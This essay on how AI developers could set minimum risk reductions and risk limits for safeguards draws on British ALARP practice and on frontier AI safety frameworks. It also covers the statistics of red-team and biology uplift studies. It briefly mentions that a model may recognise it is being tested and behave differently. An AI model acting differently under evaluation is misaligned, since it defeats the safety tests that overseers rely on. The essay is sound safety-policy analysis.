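An AI regulator that copied the backfit rule would have trouble with the burden of proof. Outside the exceptions, the NRC must do a systematic analysis before it imposes a measure, so it doesn't impose one whose effect nobody can estimate. Nuclear engineers can estimate a pump's effect from records of how often pumps and valves fail. An AI regulator might wait years for an analysis good enough to act on if the measure is a filter against a kind of attack that has hardly ever happened.

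The American rules may also change soon. Power Magazine reports that in July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, which includes changes to the part of the regulations that contains the backfit rule. According to the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear regulators remove requirement to keep radiation ‘as low as is reasonably achievable’* (2026), the agency also wants to drop a decades-old duty to keep radiation exposure as low as reasonably achievable even when it is already below federal limits. That would move radiation protection from a continuing duty to reduce risk towards limits alone.

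### Gross disproportion in Britain

In Britain the burden of proof is the other way round. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which specialists usually call making a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The meaning comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, quoted in *ALARP "at a glance"* by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. A mine owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and could leave the risk alone only by showing that these were in "gross disproportion" to it. An employer therefore has to adopt a measure even if it costs somewhat more than the harm it prevents.

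If F is the number of times by which cost may exceed benefit before the disproportion counts as gross, the employer must adopt the measure whenever

C ≤ F × L × (p₀ − p₁)

so the minimum absolute reduction is C / (F × L), the break-even reduction divided by F.

Neither the courts nor HSE has laid down a formula for F. HSE does report a rule of thumb that its nuclear inspectors took from evidence to the 1987 public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. The factor was up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) repeats these figures in the October 2025 edition of its guide for inspectors, ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*. For a filter that costs $20 million a year and guards against a $10 billion loss, they give these minimums:

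| Factor | Minimum absolute reduction | Share of a 1% baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (break-even) | 0.2 points | 20% |
| 2 | 0.1 points | 10% |
| 3 | 0.067 points | 6.7% |
| 10 | 0.02 points | 2% |

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* considers a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40 and hurt 300 others less badly. At HSE's 2003 values, including £1,336,800 for each death, the harm would come to about £37 million. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year and the plant will run for 25 years, so removing the risk entirely is worth £9,283. HSE thinks a factor above 10 is unlikely here, so the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000.

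Suppose the company is considering a £50,000 relief valve (a price that isn't in HSE's example). The valve couldn't break even, because it would have to remove more than five times the whole risk. With a factor of 10, it has to remove 54 percent of the risk.

A developer that borrows this approach should decide what the factor is for. It could compensate for the fact that the developer profits from the activity while others are exposed to the danger, or for harms that estimates tend to omit. If the developer has already raised L because it is especially averse to very large losses, a factor of 10 adopted for the same reason would count that aversion twice.

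The British rules on whose costs count don't suit filters well. HSE counts only the costs that the company itself bears, which makes sense for a factory because the company pays for almost everything. But $5 million of the filter's $20 million cost is the time and trouble of students, nurses and laboratory staff. If the developer left that out and used a factor of 10, the minimum would fall to 0.015 points. A filter that refused ten times as many people would then have the same minimum, unless it also lost the company business.

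A better version would count users' costs in full and apply the factor only to the company's own. A user whose question the filter refuses hasn't profited from endangering anyone, so there is no reason to discount that person's loss. The minimum is then

(company's cost / F + users' cost) / L

which comes to ($1.5 million + $5 million) / $10 billion, or 0.065 points. More than three quarters of that minimum now comes from the refusals, so engineers who want the filter to pass would do better to make it more selective than to make it cheaper.

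Other parts of the British system carry over more easily. Whether a company can afford a measure is irrelevant, so a struggling company has to meet the same standard as a rich one. ONR also looks for a review of options that starts with the safest one and gives reasons for choosing anything less safe. This matters when measures overlap. In the earlier example of two filters that cost $30 million each, the second wasn't worth adding because it removed only 0.25 percentage points, worth $25 million. With a factor of 2, a company that started with both filters could drop the second only by showing that it cost more than $50 million, so the company would have to keep it.

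Most British decisions don't involve such calculations. Where inspectors recognise an established standard of "relevant good practice", they generally accept it, and a company can't use a cost-benefit analysis to justify anything less effective. ONR says this is less helpful for novel technology, where good practice is only a starting point. Another danger in AI is that companies' current habits become the standard simply because everyone shares them. ONR says a practice must be good enough to meet the legal duty, which common use alone doesn't ensure.

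HSE's approach to uncertainty would be harder to accept. Its checklist notes that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more. Unless the company has used cautious inputs, it can't convincingly refuse a measure whose cost-to-benefit ratio exceeds the gross-disproportion factor by less than that margin. With a gross-disproportion factor of 10, the cost would have to be more than 30 times the benefit to justify refusal. If an AI developer's central estimate of the baseline risk is 1 in 1,000 but 1 in 100 is plausible, the margin rises to 10 and the threshold to 100 times the benefit. The developer would then have to install a $20 million filter that prevented $200,000 of expected damage a year on its central estimate, and almost every filter would pass the test.

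Critics of the British system think something like this has happened in nuclear power. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) says the sector has become too cautious in interpreting tolerable risk. Its main example is a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites, when the average person in the UK receives 2.6 from all sources. The government says the target leads regulators to demand expensive upgrades with no health benefit. That is contestable, because the government also accepts the standard model, in which every extra dose adds some risk. On that model an upgrade has a tiny benefit, and the question is whether it is worth the money.

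Lawyers have also objected to the test. In *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (2025), Lloyd Nail of the law firm Burges Salmon recalls that gross disproportion was criticised as an "unjustified gloss" on the law when the UK's highest court examined it in 2011. As of March 2026, the government intended to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry by the end of the year. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reports an assessment by the Centre for British Progress that some related clarifications of risk were more than 90 days late by late September. More than 75 years after the original judgment, nobody has settled how large the disproportion must be, so a developer that adopts the test should write down its factor before it debates a particular filter.

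### What AI companies and the EU have adopted

Companies that build the most capable AI models have published their own safety policies. METR, an organisation that evaluates such models, compares twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set capability thresholds, the levels of model ability at which a company must add safeguards.

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic set one capability threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The safeguards for models that reached it were meant to "mitigate risk to acceptable levels", but the policy gave no figure for what was acceptable. The chief executive and an internal Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the safeguards were good enough. Anthropic also reserved the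 right to lower the safeguards if another developer passed the same threshold without equivalent protection, reasoning that its own addition to the risk would then be small.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

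OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases a model that reaches the "High" capability level. At the "Critical" level, it also requires them during development. Company leaders decide whether the safeguards are sufficient, with advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it has said it would first announce the change publicly and check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

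OpenAI measures how much its models help with biological weapons relative to the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline keeps a model from falling below the threshold merely because competitors' chatbots have become just as dangerous. But it is the wrong baseline for setting a minimum risk reduction, because to decide whether a filter is worth its refusals, OpenAI would need to know how much risk the filter removes given everything else an attacker could use today.

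Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes a little closer to a risk limit. A model reaches one of its thresholds if it gives attackers with low to medium resources help that results in additional "expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm combines likelihood and size, as a risk limit does, but the framework doesn't set a maximum. Company committees judge whether the safeguards are adequate. In an earlier version, from February 2025, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

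The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Under Measure 4.1, a company that signs must define measurable tiers for each major risk, including at least one tier that its model hasn't reached. The tiers must involve capabilities but may also include estimates of risk, so a company could add a numerical limit. The company judges whether a risk is acceptable, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises it.

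| Document | Standard for safeguards | Does cost count? | Do competitors count? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Remaining risk "acceptable", no figure | No stated test | Could justify weaker safeguards; in version 3.0, also affects pausing | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Risk "sufficiently" minimised, no figure | No stated test | Could justify an announced adjustment | Company leaders, with internal advice |
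| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Severe harm made acceptably unlikely, no figure | No stated test | The earlier version made adoption partly conditional on others | Company committees |
| EU Code | Risk acceptable under tiers the company defines | Act requires proportionate measures | Not part of the tier requirements | Company, under the AI Office |

All four documents start with a capability threshold, then apply a qualitative standard to the remaining risk. None sets a minimum risk reduction, so an engineer can't use them to decide whether to add a second filter. If the model is below the threshold, the company doesn't need another filter, even a very cheap one that would prevent a lot of harm. If the model is above it, the company could use the word "sufficiently" to justify adding one more filter or ten.

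Legislation hasn't filled this gap. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, which makes it harder for a company to ignore its own policy, but the company still chooses the thresholds.

### Competitors and the minimum

A competitor's conduct can be a good reason to reject a measure, but a developer should show whether it makes the measure less effective or more costly, and by how much. It is not enough to say "our competitors don't do this." Suppose a filter stops 60 percent of attackers, and half of those go on to succeed with another company's chatbot. The filter then removes only 30 percent of the risk. The minimum stays the same, because the filter costs as much as before and an attack would be just as bad. If the filter also drives away paying customers, the lost business adds to its cost and raises the minimum.

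Reasoning about one company at a time can also give a poor result for everyone. Suppose two companies have equally capable chatbots, and the chance that somebody uses either of them to cause a $10 billion incident is 1 percent a year. Each company could install a $20 million filter, and both filters would stop the same half of attackers. If only one company installs its filter, everyone it blocks moves to the other chatbot and the risk stays at 1 percent. If both do, the risk falls to 0.5 percent. Together the filters cost $40 million and prevent $50 million of expected damage, but each company would correctly calculate that installing its filter alone achieves nothing.

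The same problem arises with pauses. A developer that is behind may remove very little risk by pausing while the leader carries on, so Anthropic's revised position makes some sense. But if two evenly matched companies both refuse to pause without a significant lead, neither will pause, even if both think the danger justifies it. For measures like these, somebody should calculate the minimum for joint adoption, and a regulator or an agreement between the companies would have to ensure that they all adopt the measure.

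### The complaint about home-made safety rules

Some critics think the companies should have used methods that other industries already had. Siméon Campos argued in the essay *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) that the policies omitted basic parts of established risk management, above all a stated level of acceptable risk. Aircraft designers, for example, must meet a numerical limit rather than promise that crashes will be "sufficiently" unlikely. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that under the American standard, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

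Koessler and her colleagues agree with part of this complaint. When they wrote, AI companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. The companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to a disaster and paid less attention to how likely that was. This can make a threshold too strict, because attackers may lack the skill or desire to use the capability. It can also make protection inconsistent. A company might tolerate a far larger risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without noticing, because it has described the two thresholds in different terms.

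But Koessler and colleagues don't recommend replacing capability thresholds with risk limits yet. They think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable, and that a company can test what a model does much more easily than it can estimate how many people will die as a result. They suggest that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then model how harm could occur to find the capability at which the risk would exceed that level. The company can then make day-to-day decisions by testing for that capability.

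The biology experts' median forecast, described earlier, was a 0.3 percent yearly chance of a large epidemic, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match the virologists. If the limit were 0.5 percent, for example, matching the virologists would be a sensible trigger for safeguards, since the risk would be under the limit before that point and well over it afterwards. If the limit were 0.1 percent, the risk would already be too high, and no capability threshold could bring it under the limit.

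At a meeting that the OECD and the UK's AI Security Institute held during the 2025 AI Action Summit, participants discussed whether the comparison with nuclear power and aviation is fair. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the comparison is difficult because frontier systems are new, keep changing and have many uses, and there are few past incidents to learn from. Others at the meeting replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks limits must wait until the technology matures, but it doesn't make today's estimates more accurate. A precise limit such as one in a billion would be of little use to a developer whose estimates may be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

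The critics' argument is strongest for the things a company can do without good estimates or decades of accident data. It can state its goal in numbers, have someone other than the people who want to release the model decide how much risk is acceptable, and explain why it chose one safeguard over another.

### Why limits need minimums, and minimums need limits

A fixed minimum can make a developer reject small safeguards that would together reduce risk substantially, and this problem grows with the number of proposals. Suppose ten safeguards would each lower the risk by 0.05 percentage points for $1 million a year. A developer with a fixed minimum of 0.1 points would reject all ten. If their effects add up, it would give up a reduction of 0.5 points, worth $50 million a year, to save $10 million a year, even though each rejection looked reasonable by itself. A risk limit would force the developer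 to consider the risk that remained after all those decisions.

The ten safeguards would have passed a cost test, since each prevents $5 million of damage. But such a test can leave people in great danger when protection is expensive. If the chance of an incident is 5 percent a year and every available measure costs slightly more than the harm it prevents, no measure passes. The public, who would suffer most of the harm, might reasonably object to bearing a 5 percent risk to save the developer money.

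Limits can fail in a similar way if they apply to one model at a time. Twenty models that each add a 0.1 percent risk together add almost 2 percent, even though every developer is within its limit. Somebody would have to set a limit for the whole industry and divide it up.

A risk limit gives a developer no reason to reduce risk further once it is below the limit, even if a cheap safeguard would halve the remaining risk. If the risk is above the limit, the limit doesn't help the developer choose between a better filter, identity checks and a delay. To make either decision, the developer has to know how much risk each measure removes and what it costs.

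British nuclear regulation combines the two. Koessler and colleagues report that a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 a year is "unacceptable", and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between those levels, ONR's attention varies with the size of the risk and the quality of the company's case. The legal duty to adopt every measure whose cost isn't grossly disproportionate applies at every level. ONR stresses that the two standards are separate. A plant can have done everything reasonably practicable and still be unacceptably dangerous, and a plant with a very low risk can still be breaking the law because it has left out something easy. (In practice ONR doesn't usually press for more once the risk is broadly acceptable, because its inspectors have more urgent things to do.)

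An AI developer could adapt this as follows. Nobody has tried it with AI.

1. Before testing, the developer writes down its risk limit, the loss from an incident and the factor by which costs may exceed benefits. If the minimum comes from a survey instead, it writes down what share of respondents must accept a measure.
2. It names the capabilities that would probably push the risk over the limit, and estimates the risk in detail when a model reaches one of them.
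3. If the risk is over the limit, it looks for combinations of measures that bring it under. Cost helps it choose between those combinations but can't excuse staying over the limit. If no combination works, it doesn't release the model.
4. Once the risk is under the limit, it keeps adding measures for as long as the next one meets its own minimum.
5. It repeats the calculation when the model, the attackers or the measures change.

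Suppose the baseline is 1 percent a year, the limit is 0.35 percent and an incident would cost $10 billion. The biology filter costs $20 million and halves the risk. Identity checks for people who ask detailed questions about pathogens cost $30 million and remove 40 percent of the remaining risk. Human review of suspicious conversations costs $25 million and removes 20 percent of the risk that remains after that.

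| Measures | Remaining risk | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | $0 |
| Filter | 0.5% | $20 million |
| Filter and human review | 0.4% | $45 million |
| Filter and identity checks | 0.3% | $50 million |
| Identity checks and human review | 0.48% | $55 million |
| All of them | 0.24% | $75 million |

On a simple cost test, the developer would install only the filter, because identity checks would cost another $30 million a year and remove a further 0.2 points of risk, worth $20 million. But the filter alone leaves the risk above the 0.35 percent limit, and adding identity checks is the cheapest way to get below it. The limit therefore makes the developer spend $10 million a year more on the checks than the harm they are expected to prevent. The extra spending pays for a promise to the public that the risk won't exceed a certain level, and anyone who thinks it is too much should argue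 for a different limit.

Human review would then remove another 0.06 percentage points of risk. That reduction is worth $6 million, and the review would cost $25 million, about four times as much. The developer would reject the review with a factor of 2 and adopt it with a factor of 10. British practice favours higher factors for higher risks, and 0.3 percent is close to the limit, so a developer that followed that practice would probably add the review. The developer would have less reason to add it if the filter and the checks had already brought the risk down to 0.01 percent.

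Neither the calculation nor a strict limit accounts for the model's benefits. A model that saved 1,000 lives a year might be worth releasing at a higher risk than one that wrote advertisements. Koessler and colleagues treat how to weigh benefits as one of the main choices in setting a limit, along with how much weight to give the cost of safety measures and how to deal with uncertainty. A developer could allow a higher limit for more valuable models, but it should do so before it knows that a particular model would need it. Otherwise it could excuse any model that exceeds the limit by overstating the model's value.

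These choices are mostly about values, which is a reason not to leave them to the developer. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk limits, though they encourage companies to experiment in the meantime. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* goes further for nuclear power and recommends that the government, rather than individual regulators, define what risk is tolerable. Participants at the OECD's meeting also wanted to involve civil society and the public, and warned that a numerical limit can hide how much of it is a value judgement. A figure such as 0.35 percent depends on someone's decision that 0.35 percent is tolerable and 0.4 percent is not.

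Even when others set the limit, the developer has an incentive to underestimate the risk. In the example, assuming a slightly larger effect for human review would bring the estimated risk with the filter and review under 0.35 percent, and the developer could then save $5 million a year and spare its users the identity checks. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk limits may encourage artificially low estimates for this reason. A minimum reduction creates a similar incentive, since a developer that dislikes a filter can underestimate how much risk it removes. People who gain or lose from a measure's adoption should therefore not be the ones who estimate its effect.

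## Showing that a measure reaches the minimum

A test of the biology filter gives an estimate of how much risk it removes, with a range of uncertainty. Suppose, as before, that the filter must remove at least 0.2 percentage points of a 1 percent yearly risk. If the estimate is 0.3 points but the range runs from 0.1 to 0.5, the filter may still fall short.

### Reading an estimate against the minimum

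Researchers usually report a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95 tests out of 100. The developer should compare the whole interval with the minimum, as in these invented results:

| Estimated reduction (points) | 95% interval | Statistically significant? | Does it reach 0.2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 | Yes | Unclear |
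| 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.15 | Yes | No |
| 0.3 | −0.3 to 0.9 | No | Unclear |
| 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.09 | No | No |

A result is significant when its interval excludes zero. The filter that removes 0.1 points has a significant effect, but the developer should reject it because the reduction is below the minimum. The filter with an interval from −0.3 to 0.9 has no significant effect, though it might remove more than four times the minimum.

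A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be large enough to matter, though people often read "no significant difference" as "no difference that matters". Suppose a test records 10 harmful outcomes in 1,000 trials without the filter and 8 in 1,000 with it. The difference isn't significant, but the confidence interval runs from an increase of 0.6 percentage points to a fall of 1.0, so the developer has learned almost nothing from the test. Similarly, Chen and colleagues couldn't rule out a worthwhile effect of muscle training, because their interval extended above the one-point minimum.

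The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial run by the AI developer Reflection, in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus with help from either Reflection's own model, Beam, or a rival, Kimi K3. Reflection mentions the small sample and a large outlier, then concludes that neither model gives novices material help. But the small sample weakens that conclusion, and comparing two models can't by itself show whether either one helps more than a search engine.

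### Equivalence tests

Researchers can use an equivalence test to show that an effect is too small to matter. They first set the bounds within which an effect would be negligible, such as a change in risk of less than 0.2 points in either direction. They then run two one-sided tests, one to check whether the data rule out a fall in risk of 0.2 points or more, and the other to check whether the data rule out a rise that large. If both tests succeed at the 5 percent level, they can conclude that the effect lies inside the bounds. Checking that the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies inside the bounds gives the same result.

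In the example with 10 and 8 harmful outcomes, the 90 percent interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.9 points. The filter therefore fails both the equivalence test and the significance test, and whether it reaches the minimum is still unknown. A developer deciding whether to reject the filter only has to show that the reduction is below the minimum, because a filter that raises the risk isn't worth adding either.

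Anyone who wants to find "no significant difference" can get it by testing very few people. This doesn't work with an equivalence test, because a small study has a confidence interval too wide to fit inside the bounds. This protection holds only if the researchers choose the bounds beforehand.

### Why rare harms need enormous tests

The number of trials needed in each group, with and without the filter, is roughly

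n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

where 7.85 reflects the usual standards, a 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. Power is the chance that the test detects an effect of the assumed size if it is real. To detect a halving of the risk, a developer would need:

| Rate without the filter | Trials per group | Harmful outcomes expected without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 430 | 43 |
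| 1% | 4,700 | 47 |
| 0.01% | 470,000 | 47 |

As the last column shows, the test always needs about 45 harmful outcomes in one group to compare with half as many in the other. Collecting that many takes many more trials when harmful outcomes are rare.

Halving the risk is also a generous assumption. The filter's minimum is a fifth of the risk, and the developer would need about 35,000 trials per group to detect a fall from 1 percent to 0.8 percent. Even that would show only that the filter has some effect. If the filter removes 0.5 points, showing that the reduction exceeds 0.2 points takes about 13,000 trials per group, compared with 4,700 to show any reduction. If the filter removes exactly 0.2 points, no number of trials will put the whole interval above the minimum.

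If each trial is a year in which somebody might commit a serious attack, 4,700 trials per group would take 4,700 years. So nobody will measure a filter's effect on catastrophes directly, and developers have to test something that happens more often, such as the chatbot's answers to harmful prompts or volunteers' performance.

### What red-team results can prove

In red-teaming, testers try to get harmful output from a model. If they send n independent prompts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. This "rule of three" comes from asking what rate p would produce no successes only 5 percent of the time. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5 percent when p is about 3/n. After 300 clean prompts, the true rate could be 1 percent. (The rule is rough for small numbers. If ten people attempt a task and all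 fail, the exact limit is 26 percent.)

The share of harmful prompts that a filter blocks can overstate how far it exceeds the minimum, because attackers can try again. Suppose the minimum is 20 percent and a filter blocks 99 percent of harmful prompts. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once, so the filter would stop only 37 percent of such people.

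In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses standard arithmetic and assumed harm rates to calculate how much a clean test result should lower the estimated chance that a model is dangerous. The model is assumed to have either a dangerous harm rate or half that rate, which would be acceptable, and the two are considered equally likely before testing. If the dangerous rate is 1 in 100, a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of a widely used test set called AdvBench, lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 50 to 7 percent. If the dangerous rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance falls only to about 44 percent, because even a dangerous model would pass 59 percent of the time. Kaur concludes that existing test sets are good enough for common harms but far too small for rare ones.

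The 520 prompts may also provide less information than 520 independent ones, because test writers produce many versions of the same request. If the prompts come in groups of 25 versions and the answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. Similarly, an expert who tries 100 variations, each based on the last answer, has run one trial.

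Skilled testers can still learn more than a large set of fixed prompts would reveal. Suppose a team succeeds against 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 50 to 10 percent. Kaur calculates that matching this result with fixed prompts would take about 4,400 prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the team also succeeds against 85 percent of acceptable models, a failed campaign lowers the chance only to 40 percent. Developers therefore need to know how often their testers succeed against a model that definitely has the dangerous ability, and almost none report it. Even this check can mislead if the new model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently.

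### How much uplift would justify the filter

A human uplift study measures how much access to AI improves people's performance at a task. Researchers randomly assign some people to use an AI model and others to work without it, usually with an ordinary search engine, and compare their results. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose reporting the uplift ratio U, the performance of people with AI divided by that of people without it.

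They want researchers to plan each study around the "smallest effect size of safety concern", and give U = 5 as an example. The study should be large enough to have a 95 percent chance of detecting an effect that size, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. At the usual 80 percent power, studies would miss one in five such models. They also recommend equivalence tests for results that aren't significant.

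For a filter, the smallest uplift that matters follows from the minimum risk reduction. A perfect filter would return attackers to what they could do without AI, so it would remove a share 1 − 1/U of their successes. If U is 5, that is 80 percent. To remove 20 percent, U has to be at least 1.25. A developer that planned its study around a fivefold uplift could therefore miss an effect that would justify the filter several times over. (This assumes that harm is proportional to successes and that blocked attackers can't use another chatbot. A leaky filter would need a larger uplift to reach the same minimum.)

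A lower minimum requires a much larger study. If 5 percent of people succeed without AI, detecting a fivefold uplift with 95 percent power takes about 76 people per group. Detecting a 1.25-fold uplift takes about 8,800 per group. No uplift study discussed in the interviews below had that many participants, so a developer with a low minimum has to choose an easier task, measure partial progress, or decide without a clear answer.

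*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter process that Amazon used to test whether a model helps people plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. People with a little scientific training wrote attack plans with or without the model, and experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. One group first planned without the model and then used it to revise, so the researchers could separate help with a new plan from help with an existing one. The model's help, or uplift, counted as material only if it was statistically significant and large enough to be meaningful. In all four fields the model sometimes gave instructions as good as an expert's, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons.

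Fixing the criteria in advance is a clear improvement. However, requiring statistical significance before calling uplift material puts the burden of proof on those who suspect danger. A study with too few participants would rarely find material uplift, even if the model were very dangerous. A developer that uses this standard should also state the smallest uplift its study could have detected, and report "inconclusive" separately from "too small to matter".

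### What practitioners say about uplift studies

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such studies. The studies they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the interviews may miss problems that companies keep private.

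Several of the problems make a finding of no uplift less reassuring. A study has to restrict participants to one or a few ways of causing harm, and one interviewee pointed out that finding no uplift there doesn't rule out uplift elsewhere. The volunteers are usually students or professionals, who may be less persistent than a real attacker. Some have never used AI and would do much better after six months of practice.

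People in the group without AI may also secretly use it. Suppose 5 percent of people succeed without AI and 15 percent succeed with it, so the true uplift is a factor of 3. If a third of the comparison group cheats, 8.3 percent of that group succeed and the measured uplift falls to a factor of 1.8. Interviewees suggested restricted laptops, physical separation of the groups, and an amnesty at the end for people who admit to breaking the rules.

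An AI company can change its model halfway through a study without telling anyone, whereas a drug stays the same during a trial. One interviewee had seen a model start refusing requests that it used to answer. Researchers could avoid this if companies guaranteed access to a fixed version. Even then, the result would apply to one model at one time, and repeating the study for the next model would mean recruiting new participants. Paskov and colleagues conclude that no single uplift study can settle whether a system is safe, and that policy should rest on several studies with different designs.

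### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help with this kind of hands-on laboratory work. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that model how someone might build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, without the usual safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

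The main outcome was completing three core tasks, which four people did with AI (5.2 percent) and five did without it (6.6 percent). The uplift ratio was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The interval rules out a fivefold uplift on these tasks, which would be enough for anyone who took U = 5 as the smallest effect of concern. It doesn't rule out an uplift of 1.25 or 2.

The trial was less informative than Hong and colleagues had planned because so few participants succeeded. They had expected 18.8 percent of participants to complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4 percent with it. With the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

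The researchers also fitted a statistical model that combined all five of the trial's tasks. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the chance of any uplift is 85.5 percent. (This range has the same upper end as the earlier one by coincidence.) They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than one they had committed to in advance. But for 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, more participants completed the step in the group with AI than in the group without it, which fits a modest benefit better than none.

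If U is 1.42, a perfect filter would remove 30 percent of these novices' successes, which is above the 20 percent minimum. If U is 2.62, it would remove 62 percent. If U is 0.74, the AI hinders them, and blocking it would make them about a third more likely to succeed. The trial is therefore inconclusive, but its results lean towards the filter being worthwhile if it works nearly perfectly. Reporting only "no significant difference" would hide that.

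The result may also be out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks. Many who failed had followed a plan that couldn't have worked, often after bad advice from a model. Of the 29 people whose plan could have worked, 12 succeeded. Those with unworkable plans might have failed at the bench even with a correct one, but according to the reanalysis, 2026 models no longer make several of the earlier models' mistakes. The 2025 trial is therefore not a sound basis for rejecting a filter for a newer model.

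### From a stand-in to real harm

Whether a filter reaches the minimum can depend on which stand-in outcome researchers measure in place of the harm itself. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and did other tasks on a computer. AI raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, roughly a factor of 3.4. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is larger because it is a ratio of odds. Judged by those tasks, a perfect filter would remove about 70 percent of novices' successes, compared with 30 percent under the laboratory estimate.

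A laboratory study comes closer to measuring the real harm, but it omits other tasks an attacker would have to complete. Hong and colleagues gave people the equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain. An attacker would also have to join the steps together, make enough of the pathogen, release it and avoid being caught. If AI helps only with the laboratory work, many of the people it helps will fail at one of these other tasks.

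No experiment can measure that last step, so the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 superforecasters and experts to judge it. They imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25 percent of people succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it. Given that result, the median forecast for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. A fivefold increase in laboratory success therefore roughly doubled the forecast risk. A filter that removed all of the uplift would cut laboratory successes with AI by 80 percent but the outbreak risk by only 57 percent, because the remaining 0.3 points would exist without the uplift.

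These forecasts can also be used to apply the minimum. Between 5 and 25 percent success, each extra percentage point of success adds about 0.02 percentage points to the yearly risk. If AI raised success from 5 to 7 percent, which is close to the uplift Hong and colleagues estimated, it would add 0.04 points, or 40 in 100,000. To justify its cost against a $1 trillion loss, a $20 million filter has to lower the risk by at least 2 in 100,000. A filter that worked perfectly but covered only a tenth of all AI use would lower it by 4 in 100,000, which is above the minimum. So when the harm is this large, an uplift too small for any trial of practical size to detect reliably could be enough to justify a filter.

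That conclusion depends on forecasts that may be badly wrong. The same forecasters had expected 27 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but only 5.2 percent did. After learning this, the 65 who answered a second survey lowered their median forecast of an outbreak from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The developer can still calculate how wrong the forecasts would have to be to change the decision. If the filter covers a tenth of AI use, an error of a factor of two would change it. If the uplift were fivefold, the filter would remove 40 in 100,000, and the forecasters would have to be wrong by a factor of 20.

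### What to do when the evidence is inconclusive

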